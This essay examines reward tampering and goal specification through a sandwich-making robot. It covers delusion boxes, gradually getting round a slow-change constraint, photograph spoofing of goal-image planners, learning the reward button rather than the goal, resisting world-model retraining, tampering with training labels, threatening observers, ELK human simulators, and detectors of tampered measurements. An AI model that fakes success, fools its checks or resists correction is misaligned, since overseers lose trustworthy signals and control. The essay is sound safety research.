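They develop Hibbard's idea of scoring the robot's beliefs about the room instead of its camera images, to guard against false inputs. The images then matter only because they keep the beliefs accurate. A robot that has just taped up a photograph of a sandwich still believes that the table behind the photograph is empty, so it gets no credit.

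This works only if the scoring rule interprets the world model's beliefs correctly, and the way the model stores them can change. In their example, one model records 90% confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1), while another records the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). If further training switched the robot from one model to the other, an unchanged rule would start rewarding the opposite of what people want. This gives the robot a reason to stop people from retraining its world model if it plans for such changes, but not if it ignores them. Demski suggests refitting the rule to its original examples whenever the world model changes.

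If the world model is trained only to predict future observations, this approach also requires that some later observation could depend on the sandwich. Otherwise, tracking the sandwich would not improve the model's predictions. The condition holds in the grid world, because an agent that has corrupted its own view can clear it again and see where the diamonds really are. It fails for a robot that could never undo the corruption, which is the case that MIRI's proposal has to handle.

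### Staying close to a known good state

Taylor and colleagues sketched a concrete version of U in 2016. It has four steps:

1. A person puts a real sandwich in the room while the robot watches.
2. The designers record the state that the robot's world model arrives at, and call it G.
3. They find a map φ (phi) that compresses any state into a short list of numbers.
4. The robot scores a state S by how close its list is to the list for G:

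U(S) = −‖φ(S) − φ(G)‖

The double bars stand for the distance between two lists, so the best possible score is 0.

The compression matters because a full state describes far more than the sandwich. Suppose it contains 1,000 numbers, ten for what is on the plate and the rest for things like the light and the crumbs on the floor. If someone takes the sandwich away and nothing else changes, ten numbers differ from G, but hundreds might differ if the robot makes a good sandwich the next morning. Without compression, the robot would score better by keeping the light constant than by making a sandwich.

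Taylor and colleagues propose choosing φ so that a simple function of φ(S) is good at predicting what the robot will observe after S, given the actions it might take. They test the idea on three states.

In state A, the robot has put a real sandwich in the room.

In state B, the robot has put a realistic photograph of a sandwich in front of the camera, placed a rock of the right weight on the scale, and tricked the person into pressing the button.

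In state C, the robot has unplugged the camera and the scale and plugged in a *delusion box*, an idea from Ring and Orseau (2011). The box is a virtual reality that the robot has programmed to feed it whatever false observations it chooses.

The observations in A and B are the same at first, but they differ if the robot acts. The agenda's sentence about moving the camera swaps the two letters. The photograph is in state B, so moving the camera would expose the paper in B, while in A the sandwich would still look like a sandwich.

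To put numbers on this, let φ consist of three predictions: the probability that the robot sees a sandwich if it keeps looking from the same place, if it moves the camera to the side, and if it cuts open whatever is on the scale. In G, all three are 1. Suppose the robot's own sandwich is a bit untidy, so that it is only 90% sure of the last two:

| State | Same view | Camera moved | Object cut open | Distance from G | Score |
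|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, real sandwich | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.14 | −0.14 |
| B, photograph and rock | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.41 | −1.41 |
| C, delusion box | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The photograph scores much worse, and the robot can find this out by predicting what would happen if it moved the camera or cut something, without doing either. This is an advantage over an observer who has to ruin sandwiches to check them, but it depends on the robot having such actions available. If the camera were bolted in place and the robot couldn't touch the scale, A and B would predict the same observations and φ would have no basis for distinguishing them.

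The delusion box gets the best score because it shows a perfect sandwich whatever the robot does inside it, whereas the real sandwich is slightly untidy. The table is still empty in the full state, but φ omits this fact because it doesn't affect any of the robot's future observations.

Taylor and colleagues admit that it isn't clear why a system would build a virtual world when it could simply make a sandwich, though they think this is more likely when the real task is very difficult. But the same limitation also matters for ordinary sandwiches. If nobody is going to test for bacteria, ham from the floor and ham from the plate lead to the same later observations. Even if the robot has recorded that it dropped the ham, φ would give it no reason to use the clean ham instead.

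### Whether a slow map excludes the delusion box

Taylor and colleagues suggest that the score may have to depend on how the robot reached a state. Just before the robot is fully inside the delusion box, it can presumably still back out, look at the table and see that there is no sandwich. That earlier state therefore predicts very different observations than A does, so its φ must be far from φ(A). If φ(C) is close to φ(A), then φ has to jump as the robot enters the box. To prevent such jumps, they propose requiring φ to change slowly from one step to the next.

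In the example, the table is empty just before entry, so all three predictions are 0 and the state's distance from G is √3, or about 1.73. Suppose φ can move by at most 0.2 per step. After one step, C is still at least 1.53 from G, so its score is at best −1.53, which is worse than the photograph's score and much worse than the real sandwich's. The requirement therefore works against a robot that enters suddenly and is judged at once.

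But the robot could enter the box gradually. Suppose the box first intercepts a random tenth of the robot's attempts to see the room and replaces what it would have seen with a sandwich. The box then intercepts another tenth at each step until it intercepts everything. After j steps, each of the three predictions is j/10. Each step moves φ by √3/10, or about 0.17, which is within the limit. After ten steps the robot is completely deluded and its score is 0, which is still better than the score for the real sandwich. The map has predicted the robot's observations correctly at every step, and φ has never jumped.

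Having φ cover many looks in a row helps less than it seems to, even though a box that misses one look in ten would soon be exposed. If the box intercepts 95.5% of looks, the chance that 50 in a row all show a sandwich is about 10%, and if it intercepts 99.8%, the chance is about 90%. The robot can tune the box so that this chance, too, rises by a tenth at each step. Closing the last gap in the box's coverage forces a jump in this chance only if φ covers an unlimited number of looks, and no actual world model predicts that far ahead.

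The robot may not need to enter gradually. If the state includes a clock, each moment inside the box is a new state, and φ can move towards φ(G) by 0.2 per step while the robot waits. Nine steps are enough to cover the 1.73.

A tighter limit would slow the robot's delusion, but it would also slow the credit for real sandwiches. With a limit of 0.02 per step, both would take at least 87 steps to reach the full score. A robot that made a sandwich in ten steps would have to stand next to it for at least another 77 to get full credit. A sandwich that a person brought in and put on the table would count as a suspicious jump. The limit separates sudden changes from gradual ones, so it would not separate a gradual delusion from the gradual making of a real sandwich.

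So the requirement doesn't exclude C unless something else forces the robot to enter quickly. Taylor and colleagues discuss only a sudden entry, and they say the approach is worth exploring but needs more work to formalise and test. Their more general idea of looking at the past seems more promising to me than slowness. A rule that uses the robot's history could withhold credit for any state the robot reached after unplugging its own camera.

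In theory, such a rule can always work if some fixed policy reliably makes a sandwich. According to *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, the rule could give reward only while the robot has followed that policy exactly. But then the designers might as well program the policy directly. A useful rule has to reward many ways of making a sandwich while still detecting the ones that involve a delusion box.

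### Robots that plan towards a goal image

Some robots already choose actions by how close the predicted result is to an example of success. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) describe one such system, from Meta, in *V-JEPA 2*. They trained an *encoder*, a network that turns images into lists of numbers called features, on more than a million hours of internet video. They then used less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm to train a second network, which predicts how the features change when the arm moves. The robot videos had no rewards or labels for success or failure.

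To give the robot a task, a person supplies a photograph of the finished result. The robot then repeats a short cycle:

1. It proposes 800 possible actions and predicts the features of the camera image after each one.
2. It keeps the actions whose predicted features are closest to those of the goal photograph, and proposes 800 more that resemble them. It does this for ten rounds.
3. It carries out the resulting action, takes a new picture and starts again.

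Each action takes about 16 seconds to plan. The quantity that the robot minimises is

‖predicted features − goal features‖

which looks very much like MIRI's formula, with the encoder in the place of φ.

Meta's successor, which Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, trained on 6,692 hours of robot actions from 12 kinds of robot, uses two cameras, one beside the arm and one on its wrist. To record the goal image, the researchers ran the robot through a set motion and put the object in its gripper by hand. This is close to the step in which a person shows MIRI's robot a real sandwich. Success rates on real arms were:

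| System | Goal images for pick-and-place | Grasp | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2, with a cup | 3 | 65% | 80% |
| V-JEPA 2, with a box | 3 | 25% | 65% |
| RoboJEPA, largest model | 1 | 67% | 27% |

RoboJEPA, the newer system, isn't necessarily worse than V-JEPA 2 at picking things up and putting them down, because the tests used different set-ups. V-JEPA 2 got two extra pictures of intermediate stages, while RoboJEPA had to work out the whole sequence from a picture of the end. On a separate task, lifting an object, RoboJEPA succeeded 50% of the time. Zholus and colleagues also tested π0.5, a Physical Intelligence model that takes written instructions. It succeeded at pick-and-place 53% of the time but never at the lifting task, perhaps because its training data rarely used the word "lift".

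Better representations seem to help a lot. In a robot-arm test environment called REALM, *Slot-JEPA* (2026), which organises its predictions around objects, reached the goal in 86.1% of attempts. V-JEPA 2.1, whose encoder RoboJEPA uses, reached it in 35.2%.

#### A photograph of the goal

None of these robots has a reward button to seize, but they belong in the middle row of the earlier table because they score a predicted camera image rather than the room itself. V-JEPA 2 encodes each frame separately, so two situations that produce the same frame get the same features. If a robot could hold up a photograph that perfectly reproduced the goal image, the distance would be zero even with no sandwich in the room. Real photographs have edges and reflections, so it would take an experiment to find out how well this would work. RoboJEPA's second camera makes the trick harder because the images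 from the side and the wrist both have to match.

The robots in the grasping, lifting and placing tasks above had no fake to choose, so those tasks don't show whether a robot would choose one. A first test wouldn't need a moving robot. Researchers could put a printed photograph of the finished task in front of the camera, encode the picture, and compare its distance from the goal with the distances for real successes and ordinary failures. If the photograph was closer to the goal than most of the real successes, they could leave one within the robot's reach and count how often the robot picked it up. Today's systems would probably ignore it, since they plan only a short way ahead and have trouble grasping even a box.

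Bhosikar, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Spoofing the Latent State*, tested a different kind of fake, in which an attacker alters the goal image. They changed each pixel by at most 4 parts in 255, which is too little for a person to see. In their example, a planner that had to push a block to a target position pushed it to a position the attacker had chosen. Random noise of twice that size did no harm. The robot wasn't cheating here, but the result shows that two pictures can look identical to a person and still be far apart in the features the robot plans with. Pictures that look different to a person may also be close together in those features, and a robot that searches for small distances would benefit from that.

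#### Plans that exploit the world model

A robot that scores its own predictions can also go wrong without any misleading sensor readings, if it finds a plan whose result its world model mispredicts. Suppose the robot considers 800 ways of moving a slice of bread, and the world model is badly wrong about five of them. If the model predicts a finished sandwich for one of those five, the robot picks that plan, because its predicted result scores higher than those of all the accurately predicted plans.

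*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) reports that this happens in practice. The usual planner keeps the candidates with the lowest predicted distance, so giving it more computing power to search longer lowers that distance but can make the plan worse. In seven of the 13 combinations of world model, task and planner tested, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan in the same search had solved.

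Unlike a robot in a delusion box, this robot finds out when its prediction is wrong. It moves the bread, takes a new picture, sees no sandwich and plans again. The same study proposes checking a plan against its own prediction before using it, which doesn't require retraining the world model. That should help with prediction errors, but a plan to hold up a photograph of a sandwich would pass the check, because the camera would show what the robot predicted.

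## Teaching the robot that the goal is the sandwich and not the label

A robot that scores the predicted room needs a rule for which rooms contain a sandwich. That rule is hard to write by hand because the robot's world model represents a room as a long list of numbers, none of them marked "sandwich". The trainers can instead show the robot many situations, have a person label each one, and let the robot find a rule that fits the labels. Arbital's *Goal-concept identification* assumes we know well enough what we want, such as a real strawberry and not a plastic one, and addresses only how to convey this to a machine. Even that is hard, because more than one rule fits the labels.

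### From the bread to the button

Since a photograph satisfies a rule about camera images, the robot has to learn about something that caused the images, which Arbital's *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data* describes as an open problem. A rule that reads the world model deals with the photograph, but the world model may also represent the person who gives the labels. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, describes the labels as the end of a chain of causes. For the sandwich, the chain might be:

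shop sells ingredients → someone makes a sandwich → sandwich is on the plate → observer sees it → observer judges it to be a sandwich → observer presses the button

The trainers want the robot's goal to be the sandwich on the plate, but a rule about any other link in the causal chain might sort the examples just as well. They can rule out the earlier links with more varied examples, such as a sandwich made with home-baked bread, or shop ingredients still in the bag. More varied examples can't rule out the button, because the button produces the labels.

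Mistakes in the labels make it harder to teach the robot the intended goal. In Yudkowsky's example, the observer slips on a banana peel and accidentally labels a scarf as a strawberry. No fact about strawberries explains that label, but a rule about what makes the button go down can explain it by including the slip.

We can estimate how much this matters if the learner weighs a rule's complexity against its fit, measuring both in bits. Suppose ten of 1,000 labels are wrong. A rule about sandwiches that treats mistakes as one-in-a-hundred accidents needs about 81 bits to account for the labels:

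10 × log₂(100) + 990 × log₂(1/0.99) ≈ 81

A rule about the button that predicted every mistake would need almost no bits to record the mistakes. The learner would therefore prefer that rule as long as describing the observer and her mistakes took fewer than 81 extra bits, or about ten characters of text. With 100,000 labels and the same error rate, the limit rises to about 8,080 bits, or a thousand characters. Collecting more labels of the same quality therefore favours the wrong rule, at least for a robot that can work out why people make mistakes.

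A weak robot can't work out how to go for the reward button instead of making the sandwich. Yudkowsky warns that a system may understand strawberries during development and human psychology only later, so the problem might first appear once the system is very capable.

### Why another label doesn't help

Demski argues in *Stable Pointers to Value II* that the problem remains even if nobody makes a mistake. His example is a system that learns to build bridges, but the same argument applies to the sandwich robot. The rule "a person labelled this situation a sandwich" always fits the training examples at least as well as "there is a sandwich". Demski takes the rule literally, so it covers only the situations that people recorded as examples for this robot and labelled as sandwiches, not everything people would call a sandwich.

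| Situation | Label | "There is a sandwich" | "A person labelled this a sandwich" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ham sandwich on the plate | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Empty plate | No | No | No |
| Photograph in front of the camera | No | No | No |
| Painted sponge that fools the observer | Yes | No | Yes |
| Imagined sandwich in a world without people | None | Yes | No |

The photograph is a useful negative example because it excludes a rule about camera images, but it doesn't help the robot choose between the two rules in the table. The trainers would need a situation that a person labelled "yes" although the right answer is "no". But as soon as they enter "no" as the right answer, "no" becomes the label, because, as Demski puts it, nobody can label the same example both positive and negative.

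A second person could check the first person's labels and correct the one on the sponge. But the robot can then learn to predict the second person's judgments instead, and Yudkowsky expects a capable system to manipulate or bypass her too.

A robot that learned the label rule would place no value on a sandwich that nobody labels. It would have as much incentive to tamper with its training records as it had to press the reward button, and it might try to add an empty plate with the label "yes". This is a form of goal misgeneralisation, and it can happen even when every label is correct.

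### Judging imagined sandwiches

The last row of the table shows Demski's suggested way out. People could judge made-up situations, including worlds where nobody is around to label anything. If a person reads about a sandwich on a table in an empty world and answers "yes", the rule about labels gets that case wrong, so the robot can drop that rule.

Her answer is also a label, but she gives it from outside the imagined world. The robot could therefore still learn a subtler rule, "a person who read a description of this situation would call it a sandwich". That rule is harmless if the description is complete and she understands it. But if the robot describes the inside of a delusion box as "a sandwich on a table", she will approve of the box.

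Demski says he isn't sure exactly how the method should work, and that it requires explaining the robot's learned models in terms people understand. This is a serious obstacle because a state of the world model may contain thousands of numbers that don't match anything people have words for. People could write the stories themselves, but someone would still have to translate "a sandwich on a table" into those numbers.

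The robot could also ask when it is unsure. In a method called "Knows What It Knows" learning, which MIRI describes in the text of Taylor's talk, the learner keeps several rules that have worked well so far. If they disagree by more than a set amount about a new case, it asks for a label instead of guessing. This provably works for small sets of rules and some simple linear ones, provided the true rule is among them.

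Asking people to label unclear cases would help the robot learn whether a wrap counts as a sandwich, but not whether its goal is the sandwich or the label, because every answer is another label. Yudkowsky points out that a real experiment would be even worse. If the robot pressed the reward button beside an empty plate, the high rating would be evidence that the button was the goal. He suggests that the system instead ask people in words which goal they mean, or describe a hypothetical case to them in detail.

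### Finding the cause while the robot only watches

Another approach is to have the robot learn what a sandwich is before it can interfere with anything. Arbital suggests starting with an environment structured as a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with probabilities attached. While the robot is passive, the algorithm has to identify one hidden cause of what the robot senses. The robot then has to keep pursuing that cause after it becomes able to break the links between the cause and its senses.

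If the camera, the scale and the observer's button usually agree, a hidden cause that affects all three explains this better than coincidence. If people block the camera, the scale and the button should still respond to a sandwich, so the hidden cause isn't the camera image. If they disconnect the button instead, the camera and the scale will still respond.

This is more promising than collecting labels alone, because the trainers can also use the structure of the model. But it only shows that the three readings have a common cause. Somebody putting a sandwich there would also cause all three, and a robot that learned this as its goal might not count a sandwich it had made itself. The trainers also have to know which part of the learned model represents the sandwich, and a real robot's model may not have a single variable for it.

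An informal forum post, *Half-baked idea*, proposes searching for the world model that contains the most objects that move and behave like those in the video. Real animals, for example, still exist when they are outside the camera's view, so a model of the world should contain more of them than a model of the screen would. The method is untested, and a commenter objected that an AI might attribute the desired properties to atoms or individual cells.

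Yudkowsky considers forbidding the algorithm from explaining the labels through the observer or the button. The robot might still learn properties of the object on the plate so complicated that together they amount to "whatever would fool the observer". Designers could try to keep everything about the observer in one part of the model, or stop the sandwich rule from becoming more complicated once it works well. He doesn't think this is impossible, but the best predictor of the labels will always involve the observer, so training for accuracy will keep favoring models that get around any such restriction.

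### Marking the fakes for a while

Yudkowsky also proposed teaching the system not to tamper, with an extra signal Q that means "that was a fake way of getting the reward". The training has two phases:

1. The trainers repeatedly widen the robot's range of actions, each time giving it a new and easier way to fake success. Whenever it uses one, Q tells it that the success was fake.
2. The trainers switch Q off and keep widening the range. The robot should now use its new abilities to make better sandwiches, without taking up the new ways to cheat.

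For example, the robot might first get access to a photograph, then a rock that weighs as much as a sandwich, and then the button. Q is then switched off, and the robot gets access to the button's cable. If it leaves the cable alone and makes sandwiches faster, it has learned something more general than a list of forbidden tricks.

But Q is also a label, and the rules "don't fake sandwiches" and "don't do things that set off Q" fit the first phase equally well. A robot that learned the second rule has no reason to leave the cable alone once Q is off. Someone also has to recognise every fake in the first phase. The test is useful because the robot's choices in the second phase show whether it generalised, but a good result would apply only to the kinds of tampering tested.

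Yudkowsky worried that the robot might learn only not to tamper with the button. If somebody else tampered with it, he would trust a system that had identified the right cause more than one trained with Q. He noted that nobody had tested the proposal when he wrote it. The experiments on tampered measurements described below test a related ability, but they use fixed examples instead of an agent whose abilities grow, so they don't run his test.

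### A reporter that might tell people what they would believe

People could ask the robot what it knows instead of teaching it a rule for sandwiches. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. It predicts what a camera will show after each sequence of actions, and picks a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. Sometimes the video shows the diamond only because a thief has tampered with the camera. To predict that video correctly, the AI presumably has to represent the tampering somewhere.

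They propose adding a *reporter*, a program that reads the model's internal computations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People can train it on cases they are able to judge and hope that it answers truthfully in the others. But two very different reporters would pass this training:

- A *direct translator* finds what the model has worked out about the diamond and puts it into words.
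- A *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions, and gives that answer.

If the robot closes a sandwich with no filling in it, the direct translator answers that there is no filling, while the human simulator answers that there is, because the bread hides the gap. On cases that people judge correctly, the two give the same answers and have the same training error. If people make mistakes, the human simulator has lower training error because it copies those mistakes.

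Christiano and colleagues tried to find training data that would separate them, and found a counterexample each time:

- Someone could operate the vault, think up tricks that fool other people, and label the results herself. A reporter could still pass by simulating a very thorough observer who checks for every trick a person could invent.
- AI assistants could teach people enough to devise subtler tricks. But the model might learn some facts through training far more cheaply than people could learn them through science.
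- People could adopt whichever model of the world lets them predict best. That model might have no part that corresponds to "diamond", so they couldn't use it to label anything except the observations.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes another idea, from a contest for solutions. Suppose two worlds produce identical video, but the diamond is safe in one and gone in the other. A human simulator gives the same answers in both, so trainers could reward reporters that respond to the difference. But a reporter might respond to something irrelevant, such as dust on the floor, unless the trainers already knew which world was which.

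These counterexamples show that training could produce a human simulator, not that it usually will. Christiano and colleagues count a strategy as failed if they can think of a single plausible case in which it fails. They find it plausible that direct translation is the most natural way for a reporter to answer, since the model has already inferred what is happening.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues prove a more general version in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026). Suppose the feedback is always correct in training, but the evaluator would make mistakes in some other situation. Then any training method that doesn't favor one perfectly performing agent over another may produce an agent that simulates the evaluator instead of being honest. The theorem doesn't give the probability of this happening.

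They also prove a stronger result. If an evaluator's training feedback contains mistakes that the agent can learn to predict, every robustly capable agent simulates the evaluator. A *robustly capable* agent gets the best possible score on the training objective however the environment changes, so it has to reproduce the mistakes to keep its score. A real robot may fall short of this ideal and ignore a few odd labels, which would be good in this case.

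Neither result rules out methods that look inside the system and favour honest reasoning over an imitation that performs equally well. Friedl and colleagues suggest using tools for interpreting a model's internals as one source of feedback. Their proofs assume that people and the AI describe the world with the same variables, which excludes the case where the robot's model has no part that corresponds to a sandwich.

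### Detecting tampered measurements

Experiments on this problem have mostly used language models. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four text datasets. Each example has several measurements and a true answer that the detection methods didn't see. In one dataset, short programs simulate the theft of a diamond. Three checks test for something shiny enough, something hard enough, and the word "Diamond" in the vault's printed description. One program removes the diamond, leaves an equally hard rock and fakes the other two checks.

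The researchers trained a model to predict the checks, then tried to find out from the model whether the diamond was really there. The training data included 5,000 trusted programs with no successful fakes and 20,000 untrusted ones, 10% of which were fakes.

One method used cases where the measurements disagreed. If a camera shows a sandwich but the scale reads zero, for example, someone may have tried to fake the sandwich and failed. The researchers trained a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to recognise these cases. They hoped it would also flag fakes that fooled every measurement.

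Four methods beat the simplest ones on the diamond programs, though the paper is inconsistent about how close they came to a probe trained on the true answers. The probe for disagreements did best on stories about an AI that might deceive its auditor, but was still far from perfect. No method clearly beat the simplest ones at spotting a faulty program that passed all its tests. Nothing in these experiments was trying to avoid detection, as a robot might if its training penalised it whenever the probe reacted.

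Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, used detectors that look more broadly for any unusual internal activity. They trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained certain names and to use a faulty rule when it contained others. The detectors learned what was normal from easy questions that the models answered correctly, and were then tested on whether they could detect the faulty rule on hard questions with new names.

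Johnston and colleagues measured success by the probability that a randomly chosen faulty case gets a more suspicious score than a normal one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When detectors could also learn from unlabelled test examples, the best detector averaged 0.791 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.936 on Mistral 7B. No detector worked well for every model and task.

Even 0.936 may not be good enough in a kitchen. If the scores of real and fake sandwiches follow bell curves of equal width, a detector that catches 90% of fakes would also flag about 19% of the real ones. At 0.791, it would flag about 55%.

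An earlier version of the test used only two names, "Alice" for correct answers and "Bob" for faulty ones, so a detector could do well by noticing the name without detecting anything about how the model reached its answer. When Johnston and colleagues used 16 names for each, one type of detector did worse or no better on every task but one. This is a small example of the problem with labels, because the detector had learned something that always appeared with the faulty rule instead of the rule itself.

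Two methods from 2026 try to get the information from the model directly. One of them, *Split Personality Training*, trains a second persona within a language model that can use the model's internal states to report information the model holds. The paper also cites earlier work in which probes recovered the right answer even when the model's output was wrong, which suggests that the information is sometimes present in the model.

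*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) trains a model under oversight of varying quality, then tries to draw on the model's idea of an ideal evaluator when people use the model. For the sandwich robot, feedback might come from a quick glance, a careful look, or a check with the sandwich cut open. The risk is that the robot extrapolates to an even more careful observer who still can't see bacteria, rather than to the truth about the sandwich.

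### Tiny and toxic sandwiches

Even if the robot learns a rule about real sandwiches, the rule may be too broad. It may allow the microscopic and toxic sandwiches from Taylor's talk, and a robot trying to finish quickly might make a sandwich the size of a crumb.

One proposed remedy is a *conservative concept*, a simple rule that accepts as few cases as possible while still covering the good examples. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* illustrates it with a guessing game in which 3, 5, 13 and 19 are in a category while 4, 14 and 28 are not. These rules all fit:

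| Rule | Whole numbers it accepts from 1 to 30 |
|---|---|
| Odd numbers | 15 |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | 9 |
| Prime numbers from 3 to 19 | 7 |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | 4 |

An ordinary learner would choose the odd numbers, while a conservative one would choose a narrower rule from the middle of the table. The last rule is too narrow to be useful, because a robot following its equivalent could only make exact copies of earlier sandwiches.

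For a robot that has seen only lunch-sized sandwiches, the narrower rule would limit size, even though nobody had shown it a tiny sandwich and called it bad. The rule should also exclude poison. In Arbital's example, an AI learns to avoid botulinum toxin in burritos after seeing one bad example, but might still use ricin. If it has seen bad examples of both, it might use radioactive iodine. With a conservative concept, the trainers don't have to think of every poison, because the good examples contain none. But a poisoned sandwich can look just like a safe one, so the rule has to apply to the sandwich in the robot's world model, not to a picture of it.

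The drawback is that the robot will reject some good sandwiches, such as one on a kind of bread it has never seen. Taylor considered this less risky than accepting a toxic one, which is surely true for sandwiches. The robot could also flag the unfamiliar bread and ask about it.

Conservatism could also help with the label problem. The robot could insist on both a sandwich and a person's label, since every good example had both. It would then reject an empty plate with a forced "yes", but also a good sandwich that nobody had labelled. It might still threaten the observer to get a label for a real sandwich. Arbital's idea of *conservative planning* is meant to prevent this by preferring methods that resemble earlier, approved ones, such as buying ingredients from a shop. Nobody threatened an observer in the training examples, so a plan that includes a threat should look unusual, and the robot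 could show that step to a person before carrying it out.

A capable planner could still find loopholes. If it looks for the cheapest sandwich that fits the concept, it may choose one made with ordinary ingredients and methods but with ham that is a week too old.
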